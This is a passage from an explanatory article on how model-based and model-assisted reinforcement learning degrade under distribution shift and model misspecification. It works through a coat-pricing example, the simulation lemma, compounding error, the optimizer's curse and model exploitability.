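# How model-based and model-assisted reinforcement learning degrade under distribution shift and model misspecification

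## Fitted models, learned policies and the ways conditions can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Companies use it to set prices, manage stock and recommend products, and engineers use it to control machines. Learning can take a lot of practice. On Atari video games, for example, a well-known method called Rainbow learns from millions of frames, equal to many days of play (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

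A shop cannot try out millions of prices on its customers. So people often fit a model of the environment, such as a demand curve or a customer simulator, to the data they have and train the agent partly or wholly on it. The agent then needs less real experience, but the model adds a source of error. It may have the wrong form, and even an accurate model can become inaccurate when customers change.

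### A shop with a few coats left

Suppose a shop is selling off its last coats. Each morning it picks one of three prices, and one customer comes in that day. The customer buys with probability 80% at $60, 62% at $80 and 40% at $100.

The *state* is the situation in which the agent decides, here the number of coats left. The *action* is the price, and the *reward* is the day's revenue. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "charge $100 while any coat remains". The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a dollar tomorrow counts as 90 cents today. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on.

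The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Suppose one coat is left and the shop always charges $100. With probability 0.4 it sells the coat today, and with probability 0.6 it faces the same situation tomorrow. So V = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ $87. The same calculation gives $75 for always charging $80 and $59 for always charging $60. Charging $100 has the lowest expected revenue today, $40 against $50 and $48 for the other two prices, but the highest value because an unsold coat can still be sold later.

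The *Q-function* Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally just by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

The shop does not know the purchase probabilities, of course. Q-learning is a way to find the Q-values from experience. The agent keeps a table of estimates, and after each day in which it took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it makes one correction:

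Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *learning target*. Suppose the shop has two coats, charges $100 and sells one. Its current estimate for charging $100 with two coats is 120, its best estimate with one coat left is 80, and η is 0.1. The target is 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 172, so the estimate rises from 120 to 125.2.

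If the agent keeps trying every price in every state and lowers η at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values. Q-learning is also *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about the best policy from data that another policy produced, such as an old sales log. In larger problems a neural network replaces the table. The best-known version is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, and Murphy notes that Q-learning with approximation may diverge.

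### Two kinds of model

A model of the environment consists of a transition model P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state, and a reward model R(s, a), which gives the expected reward. In the coat shop, both follow from the probability of a sale at each price.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) explains that econometricians use "model" to mean a set of restrictions that data could refute, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a simulator that a program can call. A *structural model* can be both. Its functional form comes from theory, it has a modest number of parameters fitted to data, and an agent can then train in it.

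The standard structural model of customer choice is the logit. For a single product at price p it reads:

P(buy) = exp(α − βp) / (1 + exp(α − βp))

The parameter α measures how much customers like the coat, and β how strongly the price puts them off. Suppose the shop has only charged $60 and $100. Its sales at those two prices give α ≈ 4.07 and β ≈ 0.045, and the formula predicts a 62% chance of a sale at $80, which happens to be right in this example. Every sale helps estimate the same two numbers, whatever the price, so the model needs little data and can predict sales at prices the shop hasn't tried.

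This simplicity requires a strong assumption about shape. With several products, the logit also implies that the ratio between any two products' shares does not depend on what else is on offer, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a hotel adds a second sea-view room, the formula predicts that it will draw guests from all the other rooms in proportion to their shares, though in reality most would probably come from the first sea-view room.

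A neural network has thousands of weights or more and can fit almost any curve with enough data, but where data are thin, little constrains the fit. The difference in parameter count is large even in small problems. For example, *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) uses a logit with 47 parameters alongside a neural network for the Q-values with about 22,000.

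### Which numbers come from the model

The simplest way to classify a method is to check which quantities in its learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), were observed rather than estimated.

In *model-free* learning, r and s′ are both observed. The shop charged $100, a customer paid, and there is now one fewer coat in stock. The only estimated part of the target is the agent's own prediction of future rewards after s′.

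In *model-based* learning, the fitted model supplies r and s′ in place of the environment, and real data affect the values only through the fitted model. Murphy describes two ways to use the model. In decision-time planning, the agent searches through possible futures in the model each time it has to act. In background planning, it generates imaginary experience in advance and trains a policy on it.

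*Model-assisted* learning lies between model-free and model-based learning. The agent learns values from real experience and uses a model to fill gaps, shorten delays or reduce variance. Suppose a shop lets customers return a coat within two weeks for a full refund, so it does not know on the day of the sale what it has earned. A model-free agent has to wait two weeks to compute its learning target. A model-assisted agent can use a model of returns to estimate the expected refund and learn the same day.

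Model-based and model-assisted methods overlap. Murphy's general outline of a model-based agent has separate switches for updating the policy with real data and with imagined data, and a designer can turn on both. The label therefore matters less than how model error can reach the value estimates. If customers return 20% of coats but the model predicts 10%, the target counts each $100 sale as $90 instead of $80. Training on more sales doesn't reduce this error, because each new sale is also overvalued by $10. The value error that remains however long the agent trains is called the *bias floor*. It disappears only if something later corrects the target, such as the actual refunds when they arrive.

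### The stricter meaning of "assisted" in surveys

Survey statisticians have argued about this for decades and use more exact terms. The 1992 textbook *Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, by Carl-Erik Särndal, Bengt Swensson and Jan Wretman, popularized the term "model assisted".

Suppose a statistical office wants to estimate the total sales of 1,000 shops. It has a tax record for each shop and last year's formula for predicting sales from tax records, and it visits 100 shops chosen at random. A purely model-based estimate adds up the 1,000 predictions. If the formula's prediction is $4,000 too low for every shop, the estimated total is $4 million too low.

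The model-assisted estimate starts from the same sum and adds a correction. For each of the 100 visited shops the office takes actual sales minus predicted sales, and it multiplies the result by ten, since each visited shop stands for ten. In the example the correction is 100 × $4,000 × 10 = $4 million, exactly what was missing. Because chance alone decided which shops to visit, the correction is right on average whatever formula the office uses. A poor formula leaves large, scattered differences and hence an imprecise estimate, and a good one leaves small differences and a precise estimate. (If the office fits the formula to the same 100 shops, the property holds approximately, in large samples.)

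Model-based inference needs a model that is true or close to it, while model-assisted inference stays valid if the model is false and is more precise if the model is good. In *An Interview with the Authors of the Book Model Assisted Survey Sampling* (Kott, Swensson and colleagues, 2005), conducted by the survey statistician Phillip Kott, Swensson quotes the book's summary: "Our procedures are thus model assisted, but they are not model dependent." He is cautious because he thinks that, for most human and business populations, the available social science theories are not strong enough to justify assuming that a model is true.

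Some statisticians would disagree with this ranking. *Randomization-assisted model-based survey sampling* puts the model first and keeps random selection mainly as protection against model failure. *To model or not to model?* suggests that models can give reliable and efficient estimates if they account for the sample design and make only weak assumptions about functional form. Both approaches still allow for the formula being wrong.

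The term "assisted" has a much looser meaning in reinforcement learning than in survey statistics. The survey guarantee depends on real outcomes that correct the predictions and on knowing each case's probability of entering the sample. A learning method can be called model-assisted without having either. Shen and Jaillet's choice-model-assisted method is one example. Their theorem leaves a permanent error that grows with the error of the choice model, so a survey statistician would call the method model-dependent.

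### What can change

Distribution shift, broadly defined, is any difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which the policy operates. The term covers several distinct cases.

An agent can lack relevant data even when the environment has not changed. The shop's log contains only days at $60 and $80, so if its new policy charges $100, the agent has no data at that price, even though the customers are the same. *Coverage* is how well the training data represent the states and actions that a given policy visits. Poor coverage is a particular danger for model-based learning because the agent may rely on the model where nobody has checked it. In the worst case, the agent may choose a policy only because the model overestimates how well it performs there, which is called *model exploitation*.

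The mix of situations can also change while the response to each one stays the same. For example, the season may start with ten coats instead of the usual three, or more of the customers may be tourists, who buy exactly as tourists always did. Statisticians call this change in inputs *covariate shift*. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) defines it as a setting where the distribution of inputs may differ between training and testing, but the expected outcome for any given input is the same.

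An *in-family shift* goes further by changing the response itself. Suppose customers become twice as sensitive to price. Their probability of buying is still 80% at $60, but is now 40% at $80 and 10% at $100. A logit with β ≈ 0.090 and α ≈ 6.76 describes these customers perfectly. But the shop's frozen model still predicts a 40% chance of a sale at $100, and it will be 30 percentage points too high until somebody refits it on new sales.

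In an *out-of-family shift*, no parameter values make the model match the new conditions. Suppose half the customers are now bargain hunters, who have an 80% chance of buying at $60 and never buy at a higher price, while the other half have an 80% chance of buying at any of the three prices. The overall chance of a sale is then 80% at $60, 40% at $80 and 40% at $100. No logit curve fits all three points, because it cannot fall from 80% to 40% and then stay at 40%.

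The shop's model is now *misspecified*. No setting of its parameters reproduces the environment, so some error remains even with unlimited data. *Estimation error*, by contrast, comes from finite data and shrinks as the data grow. With 100 customers at $100, the observed share of buyers will typically miss the true 40% by about 5 points, and with 10,000 customers by about half a point. If the shop fits a logit to unlimited sales data, spread evenly over the three prices, the predictions settle at about 73%, 54% and 33%, which are off by 7, 14 and 7 points.

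Amortila and colleagues make the same separation in a bound on the error of ordinary least-squares regression. One term falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations n grows. The other stays the same regardless of n and depends on ε, a limit on how much the closest member of the model family differs from the true function at any input.

A wrong model can still lead to the right decision. With the predictions of 73%, 54% and 33%, the shop with one coat left would still choose $100, which is the best price. But if its log holds only $60 and $80, the logit fits both observed points exactly and predicts a 10% chance of a sale at $100, where the true chance is 40%. The shop then chooses $80, worth about $70 to it, instead of $100, which is worth $87. No check against the log would reveal the problem, because the model is exactly right at both logged prices.

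Some researchers draw the boundary of "shift" more narrowly. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one step of interaction as a product of five factors:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

where o is what the agent observes of the state. Each factor is a possible source of shift: the starting state, the observation, the way the policy runs (rounding its numbers to suit cheaper hardware, say), the transitions and the rewards. The change can come between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or both. Gaps in coverage and the agent's own learning do not count, because nothing that generates the data has changed. Obstacles that move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule are no shift either, though replacing the rule is one.

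The narrow definition helps specify which part of the environment changed, and their experiments show why that matters. They trained three model-free methods in a small grid world, changed one component after 250 episodes and let training continue. DQN recovered best when the transitions changed, but for PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, that change was the most harmful of the five. With five runs per condition in one toy environment, the exact rankings deserve little weight, but the results cast doubt on general claims of "robustness to shift".

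The wide definition is more useful for a fitted model, because the model can fail even when the world has not changed. Knowing which of the five components changed also isn't enough to determine whether refitting can correct the model. The doubling of price sensitivity and the arrival of bargain hunters both change the transitions, but refitting fully corrects the logit only after the doubling.

### Measuring the damage

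Comparing the return before and after a shift is a poor way to measure how much a policy has degraded, because the return can fall while the policy remains optimal. Suppose a customer now enters the coat shop only every other day on average. With one coat left, the policy of charging $100 was worth $87 and is now worth $71. The drop comes from having fewer customers, since $100 is still the best price.

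With the customers who became twice as sensitive to price, charging $100 is worth only $53 to the shop, a fall of $34. The shop's best price is now $80, which is worth $70. About half of the fall was therefore unavoidable, and the other $17 came from charging the wrong price.

That cost, called *regret*, is the difference between the expected return of the best policy and that of the policy in use. When the environment keeps changing, there may be no single best policy to compare with. For this case, Murphy gives *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent at each moment with the optimal policy for the environment at that moment.

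The best achievable return is usually unknown outside small examples. A practical substitute is to train a model-free agent on the same experience and run both agents under the new conditions. In Shen and Jaillet's simulated hotel, a 15% fall in demand cut the revenue of both learners by 40% or more, so only the gap between them can be evidence about the choice model. However, both agents may be far from the best policy. Where a simulator is available, an agent trained afresh in the changed environment is a more demanding comparison.

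Percentage losses can also mislead. Wibowo and colleagues reworked published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests agents under altered visual conditions. In its driving simulator, with mildly changed weather and lighting, a method called DrQ lost about 17% of its training score and another, PIE-G, lost about 37%. PIE-G still drove much better in the changed conditions, scoring 57 to DrQ's 32, because its training score had been much higher.

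If an agent keeps learning after the shift, timing matters too, because an average over the whole period can hide a deep drop followed by a full recovery. Wibowo and colleagues therefore report the immediate change in performance, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions, separately from the later lowest point, the time taken to reach a set target, and the final level. They put all of these measures on a scale with fixed bounds for each task. An environment that offers less reward lowers even a perfect policy's score on this scale, so the scale is safer for comparing methods under one shift than for comparing shifts.

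## From model error to value error

A fitted model makes errors in its one-step predictions, such as predicting a 33% chance of a sale tomorrow when the true chance is 40%. But an agent chooses actions by comparing returns over many steps, so the damage depends on how much these small errors can distort its estimates of those returns. The basic result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to study efficient exploration.

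### The simulation lemma

Take one policy and run it twice, once in the real environment and once in the fitted model. Write V(s) for its real value from state s and V̂(s) for its value in the model. Two numbers describe how accurate the model is over a single step, in the state and action where it is worst:

- eᵣ is the largest error in the expected reward.
- eₚ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the real chance of a sale is 40% and the model has 33%, eₚ is 0.07.

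Statisticians call eₚ the total variation distance. Some papers, such as *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), use the L1 distance instead, which is twice as large, so their formulas contain an extra factor of one half.

A value is today's expected reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state. Subtracting the model's value from the real one gives three parts:

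V(s) − V̂(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V + γ Σ P̂ (V − V̂)

The sums run over all possible next states. The reward part, R − R̂, is at most eᵣ. The part with P − P̂ comes from probability in the wrong place. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, every state is worth between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so moving a share eₚ of the probability changes the average by at most eₚ R_max/(1 − γ). The part with V − V̂ is tomorrow's value error. It is at most γD, where D is the largest value error in any state. Together:

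D ≤ eᵣ + γ eₚ R_max/(1 − γ) + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the simulation lemma:

D ≤ eᵣ/(1 − γ) + γ R_max eₚ/(1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps whose rewards count. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A reward error can recur at every step, so its effect on value is multiplied by the effective horizon. A transition error can also recur at every step, and each time it can put the model in the wrong state and make all later rewards wrong, so its effect is multiplied by the square of the horizon. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly distinguishes "response error", a wrong reward in the right state, from "state-displacement error", which comes from being in the wrong state.

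Because the horizon is squared, the transition term grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and eₚ = 0.02, the term is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 198, and the bound is useless because values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

The lemma's bound can also be very loose on short horizons. In the coat shop after the bargain hunters arrive, with one coat left, the logit predicts a 33% chance of a sale at $100 when the true chance is 40%. Always charging $100 is worth $87 in reality and $83 in the model, an error of $4. For this one coat priced at $100, the lemma allows an error of $322, given eᵣ = $7, eₚ = 0.07 and a largest expected reward of $40.

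The three-part formula shows why the real error is so small. The model underestimates today's revenue by $7. But it also predicts that the coat stays in stock 7 percentage points more often, and a coat in stock tomorrow is worth 0.9 × $87 today, so this adds back about $5.50. The remaining $1.50 error recurs only until the coat sells. The lemma adds the absolute sizes of the errors, so it doesn't account for this cancellation.

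Rawat measured the same kind of gap in a small problem where the agent decides whether to keep or replace an engine. With 25 samples for each state and action, the average value error was 0.50 and the average bound was 14.0, although no value could exceed 10. Rawat's bound uses the L1 distance without the factor of one half, but halving it would still leave it 14 times as large as the actual error. With 5,000 samples, the error fell to 0.04 and the bound to 1.0. These fitted models had only estimation error, whereas with a misspecified model the bound would at some point stop falling as samples were added.

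### A bound that cannot be improved

Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that part of the looseness comes from the derivation. The recursion adds another eₚ of misplaced probability at every step, even though probability that is already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. With eₚ = 0.02, the total reaches 100% after 50 steps and then keeps growing.

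Lobel and Parr therefore track the overlap, the share of probability that the model and the environment still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − eₚ of the overlap, so at least (1 − eₚ)^t remains after t steps. With eₚ = 0.02, at least 36% remains after 50 steps.

In the worst case, the real environment pays the full reward everywhere, while the model pays 1 − eᵣ on the overlap and nothing elsewhere. Adding up the discounted differences gives, for rewards between 0 and 1:

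D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − eᵣ)/(1 − γ(1 − eₚ))

With eᵣ = 0 and eₚ = 0.02, this bound is 1.5 at γ = 0.9, slightly below the old bound of 1.8. At γ = 0.99, it is 66, compared with 198 for the old bound.

A two-state example reaches the bound exactly, so no smaller bound based on eᵣ, eₚ and γ alone can hold in general. In the example, a machine runs forever and earns 1 per step, but the model gives it a 2% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. At γ = 0.99, the machine's true value is 100, but its value in the model is about 34, because the modelled breakdowns lower the effective discount factor to 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97. The original lemma is the linear approximation to this bound for small errors, and it is accurate only when eₚ is much smaller than 1 − γ.

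Long horizons still require a very accurate model. With perfect rewards, guaranteeing a value error below a tenth of the largest possible value requires eₚ to be below about 1.2% at γ = 0.9 and 0.11% at γ = 0.99. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same formula in reverse to find how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from changing what the model learns, not from better analysis of the gap. This is right for bounds built on worst-case errors, but a bound that uses more information, such as the model's accuracy in the states a policy visits, can still be much smaller.

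### From value error to lost reward

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two environments. The agent's loss, or regret, instead compares two policies in the real environment.

Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most 2D, because the model can undervalue the best policy by up to D and overvalue another by up to D. For example, suppose D is 1 and the two policies are worth 10 and 8.1. The model's estimates could be 9 and 9.1, in which case the agent picks the worse policy and loses 1.9. A loss above 2 is impossible because at least one estimate would have to be off by more than 1.

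Doubling can make even the tight bound useless. At γ = 0.99 and eₚ = 0.02, the bound rises from about 66 to about 133, but no policy can lose more than 100.

By the same argument, the agent chooses correctly if the best option beats every other by more than 2D. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this for an agent that simulates H steps for each candidate action and then scores the outcome between 0 and 1. If the simulator misplaces at most 2% of the probability per step and the scoring is perfect, the value error after five steps is at most 0.1, so the agent chooses correctly when the best action leads by more than 0.2. The bound for an agent that predicts the final score directly has no factor of H. It still depends on the accuracy of those predictions, and it doesn't show whether accurate predictions are easier to achieve than an accurate simulator.

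### When predictions are fed back into the model

Total variation ignores distance. If a model predicts that a robot arm will stop 1 mm from where it really stops, the model puts all of the probability in the wrong place, so eₚ is 1, the same as for an error of a metre. This makes the simulation lemma a poor fit for continuous states.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. For the robot arm, it is 1 mm. Let Δ be the largest one-step error measured this way.

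To look several steps ahead, a program feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, so yesterday's error becomes part of today's input. How much this matters depends on the *Lipschitz constant* K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. After n steps, the error is at most K times the error after n − 1 steps, plus a new Δ. For a fixed sequence of actions, that adds up to:

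error after n steps ≤ Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K can be the constant of the model or of the real environment, whichever is smaller. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the limits are:

| K | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 1.9 m | 455 m |

Below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off. At 1, errors simply add up. Above 1, they can grow geometrically, which is what people usually mean by compounding error.

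For values, discounting works against this growth. If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, Asadi and colleagues bound the value error by

γ K_R Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

This is finite only if γK < 1, so discounting must reduce the weight of future errors faster than the dynamics amplify them. At γ = 0.9, K must stay below about 1.11.

When this condition fails, the bound on the value error becomes infinite, but the error itself cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Rawat's statement that model-based planning diverges in this case is therefore too strong.

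*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to learned rewards and to policies that respond to the state. The extended bound assumes γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_f corresponds to K and L_π measures how strongly the action changes with the state. The paper leaves open what happens when this condition fails.

The condition can fail even when errors shrink. For example, suppose a cart's next position is s + a, and its policy always moves it halfway back to zero, so a = −s/2. Any error in the position halves at each step. But L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so at γ = 0.9 the product is 1.35. The condition fails here because L_π measures how strongly the policy reacts, not whether its reactions correct the error.

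Timor and colleagues also checked their bound on 525 test problems that satisfied the condition, and it held on all of them. At the median, the bound was 29 times the actual error in one benchmark and 286 times in the other. But in the most extreme case of each benchmark, the actual error came within about 0.1% of the bound. So even though the bound is loose on most problems, the error on a new problem could still be close to it.

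### Why model-based learning has a bad reputation

Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that compounding error is not, in theory, a special weakness of model-based learning, though practitioners often describe it as one. Relative to the largest possible value, the error in the simulation lemma grows linearly with the horizon. Almost every method that learns from single transitions, including many model-free ones, does at least that badly. For finding a good policy, the bounds for popular model-free methods often grow with the square of the horizon on the same scale.

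Jiang suggests that the problem comes from the one-step error. The theory requires this error to be small in total variation. A model can achieve this if it outputs probabilities and is trained by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed transitions most probable. But most deep learning systems use a deterministic model that predicts a single next state, and train it to minimise the squared distance to the observed one. A small squared distance does not guarantee a small total variation error.

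In the coat shop, with three coats in stock and a 40% chance of a sale, tomorrow's stock is either two or three. The single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is 2.6 coats. A model that predicts this puts all its probability on an impossible outcome, so eₚ is 1, and its next prediction has to start from 2.6 coats, which appears nowhere in the data. Jiang cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie in which models of raw pixels easily produced images that the real system could never show, and errors often accumulated badly afterward.

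Squared distance can still work if the model's own value function is smooth. If moving the state by one unit changes that value by at most L, a prediction that is off by Δ changes it by at most LΔ. A predicted stock of 2.6 coats does little harm if the value of the stock rises almost in a straight line from two coats to three. Squared distance suits linear control problems well because their value functions are quadratic and, with Gaussian noise, minimising squared error is the same as maximum likelihood.

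This account is consistent with the geometric growth in the table above. In the setting that Asadi and colleagues study, the value function's slope L can be as large as K_R/(1 − γK). Multiplying LΔ by γ/(1 − γ), the sum of the discount factors for the steps at which the error recurs, gives their bound. If the dynamics stretch distances, the value function can be very steep, and a bound that is linear in the horizon then has a large constant.

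Jiang offers this as one possible explanation but does not test it experimentally. The maximum likelihood guarantee also assumes that the model family contains the true model and that the data cover the states the policy visits. No amount of training can make a logit fit the bargain hunters, so better training would remove the 2.6 coats but not the misspecification. Training a model only on the rewards it predicts, as the game-playing program MuZero roughly does, is not always safe either, and Jiang constructs counterexamples to that loss.

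### When a large value error costs nothing

These results all bound the error in the values, as does a bias floor like the one in Shen and Jaillet's convergence theorem for hotel pricing. But the agent uses the values only to rank its options, so a model that doubles every return still leads to the best policy despite its large value error. In Rawat's engine problem, every fitted model led to the optimal policy, even with 25 samples.

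Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, work out when this happens. They start with *bandits*, problems where the agent repeatedly picks an option and gets a reward, with no state to carry over. In their example, two options have true rewards of 20 and 3. The model has a single parameter θ and predicts 3θ for the first option and θ for the second, so its predictions always have a ratio of three to one.

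No single θ fits both rewards. Fitting to data on the first option alone gives θ = 6.7, which predicts rewards of 20 and 6.7 for the two options. Fitting to data on the second alone gives θ = 3, which predicts 9 and 3. Any mixture of the data gives a θ between these values, so the model always correctly ranks the first option higher.

The ranking can also be right when the options are much closer. If they pay 20 and 18, even the best-fitting θ misses by 8.5. The difference of 2 between the options is far below the safety margin of twice the error, yet every positive θ still ranks the first option first. If the rewards were 18 and 20 instead, the best fit would miss by 10.5, not much worse, but the model would always prefer the wrong option. The agent would lose 2 every time it followed the model, however much data it had.

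Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the truly best option first for every possible mix of data. For a linear model with d parameters, it is enough to check the exact fits through each set of d options that determines the parameters, because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of those. For problems that are robust by at least a small margin, they prove that two standard algorithms, ε-greedy and LinUCB, have total regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. ε-greedy usually picks the option with the highest prediction and sometimes a random one, while LinUCB favours options whose rewards are still uncertain. Earlier worst-case results had shown that a misspecified model can cause a constant loss per round forever.

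The coat shop with bargain hunters fails a similar test. Its logit has two parameters, so any two of the three prices determine it. The curve through $60 and $80 leads to the wrong price for the last coat, as before, while the curves through the other two pairs lead to the right one, $100. (The theorem itself covers linear models, so for the logit this is only an analogy.)

With several stages, the condition becomes stricter. Banerjee and Gopalan study fitted Q-learning, which needs no transition model and works backwards from the last stage, using each stage's fitted values as targets for the stage before. They require the fit for each stage to rank the best action first in every state whenever the values for the next stage do. If this remains true when the data frequencies change by up to δ, the agent finds the optimal policy with high probability after a number of episodes that grows with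 1/δ², regardless of the size of the value error. Checking the condition in advance requires knowing the best actions, so the theorem explains why bad values can produce good decisions, but we can't use it to certify a particular model.

An agent can choose the wrong action even when its model ranks the last-stage rewards correctly, because it has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. Banerjee and Gopalan give a two-stage example in which the fitted function preserves the order of the later rewards but compresses the differences between them. As an illustration, suppose one action yields a reward of 5 now and 10 later, and another yields 4 now and 20 later. Without discounting, the second is better by 9. If the fit shrinks the later difference from 10 to 0.5, the model still ranks the later rewards correctly, but the first action now looks better by 0.5 and the agent chooses it.

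## Optimising a policy against an imperfect model

Suppose the coat shop now has far more coats than it can sell. It no longer has to save any for later customers, so the best price is the one with the highest expected revenue per day. With the bargain hunters among its customers, that revenue is $48 at a price of $60, $32 at $80 and $40 at $100.

The shop's log covers thousands of days, all at $60 or $100. A logit model fits the sale rates at both prices exactly and predicts a 62% chance of a sale at $80, where the true chance is 40%. In the model, $80 earns about $50 a day and looks like the best price. The shop switches to $80 and earns $32 a day, less than it earned at either $60 or $100.

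The model is accurate at every price in the log. The shop moves to $80, the one price where the model is wrong, because the model overestimates sales there. An optimiser picks the policy with the highest predicted return, so overestimating a policy's return makes the optimiser more likely to pick it. If the model had underestimated sales at $80, the shop would have stayed at $60 and lost nothing.

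### Why the winning policy is usually overrated

The same selection happens when the errors are purely random. Suppose five pricing policies are each worth $80, and the model values them at $76, $83, $79, $88 and $74. The errors average zero, but the shop picks the policy valued at $88 and earns $8 less than it expected.

The disappointment grows with the number of candidates. If every policy is still worth $80 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $5, the highest estimate averages about $88 among ten policies and $96 among a thousand. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces this bias to Jensen's inequality, which here means that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the average estimate for any single policy. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), researchers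 have described the effect as the winner's curse in auctions and as post-decision surprise or the optimizer's curse in management.

The shop loses no money in this example, because all the policies are equally good. It can lose money when the model is less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose ten policies stay close to the prices in the log, each is worth $80, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of $1. Ten other policies use untried prices, are worth only $70 each, and have errors with a standard deviation of $10. On average, the highest estimate is about $81.50 in the first group and about $85.40 in the second. The shop picks a policy with untried prices about three times out of four and loses roughly $10 each time. Testing the model on the logged prices would have shown errors of only about $1.

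In sequential decision problems, a policy also determines which states the agent reaches. Optimisation can steer the agent towards states that are rare in the data, where the data do little to constrain the model's predictions.

More data reduces chance errors but does not remove misspecification. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited data, in which an outcome depends on a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak at a high dose, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. If the peak is 100 at a dose of 0.99, a straight line fitted through the origin has a typical error of under 6 points. But the line predicts its highest outcome, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0.

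People often try to avoid the winner's curse by choosing the policy with one half of the data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half. This helps against chance errors, but here both halves produce the same line, so the evaluation repeats the same overestimate. Bastani and colleagues show that this approach can also fail when the model family contains the true model, because methods that prevent overfitting systematically bias predictions where data are sparse.

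They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data constructed so that no assignment could beat a random one. A published method that evaluates assignments using a model's predictions still gave estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The gains in those studies may still be real, because one of the research teams has since established gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.

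Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimised a decision with an estimated model and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 estimated that improvement from model predictions, and 35 of the 53 used the same model that had produced the policy. Nearly half of the 53 were about revenue management, which includes pricing.

The survey statisticians' correction works here even if the model is wrong, provided that the shop set its prices at random with known probabilities and evaluates the policy on different days from the ones it used to choose the policy. The log must also include some days at $80, so the correction can't help the shop with the full warehouse.

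### When the model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation by rankings. Write J(π) for the real expected return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if two policies exist with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′)

In the warehouse example, π charges $60 and π′ charges $80. The definition refers to a particular set of policies and reward function, so a model can be safe for one set of policies and exploitable for a larger one.

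The theorems exclude two special cases. In the first, the model ranks every pair of policies exactly as reality does, which makes it *equivalent* to reality however inaccurate its predicted returns are. In the second, all policies have the same return, either in the model or in reality.

The first result is that every model outside the two special cases is exploitable if the policy set contains all non-stationary policies. These policies can change their behaviour over time, for example by charging $100 for a week and $60 afterwards. The proof uses the fact that blending two policies blends their returns. If a model is not equivalent to the real environment but reverses no pair of policies, some pair must have equal returns in one and unequal returns in the other. Blending a small enough amount of a third policy into one of the pair can break the tie in the wrong direction without changing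 the other ranking, so the pair is now reversed.

Most algorithms search among stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. An *open set* of these policies contains, along with each policy, all those with sufficiently similar action probabilities. By the main theorem, every model outside the two special cases is also exploitable on any such set.

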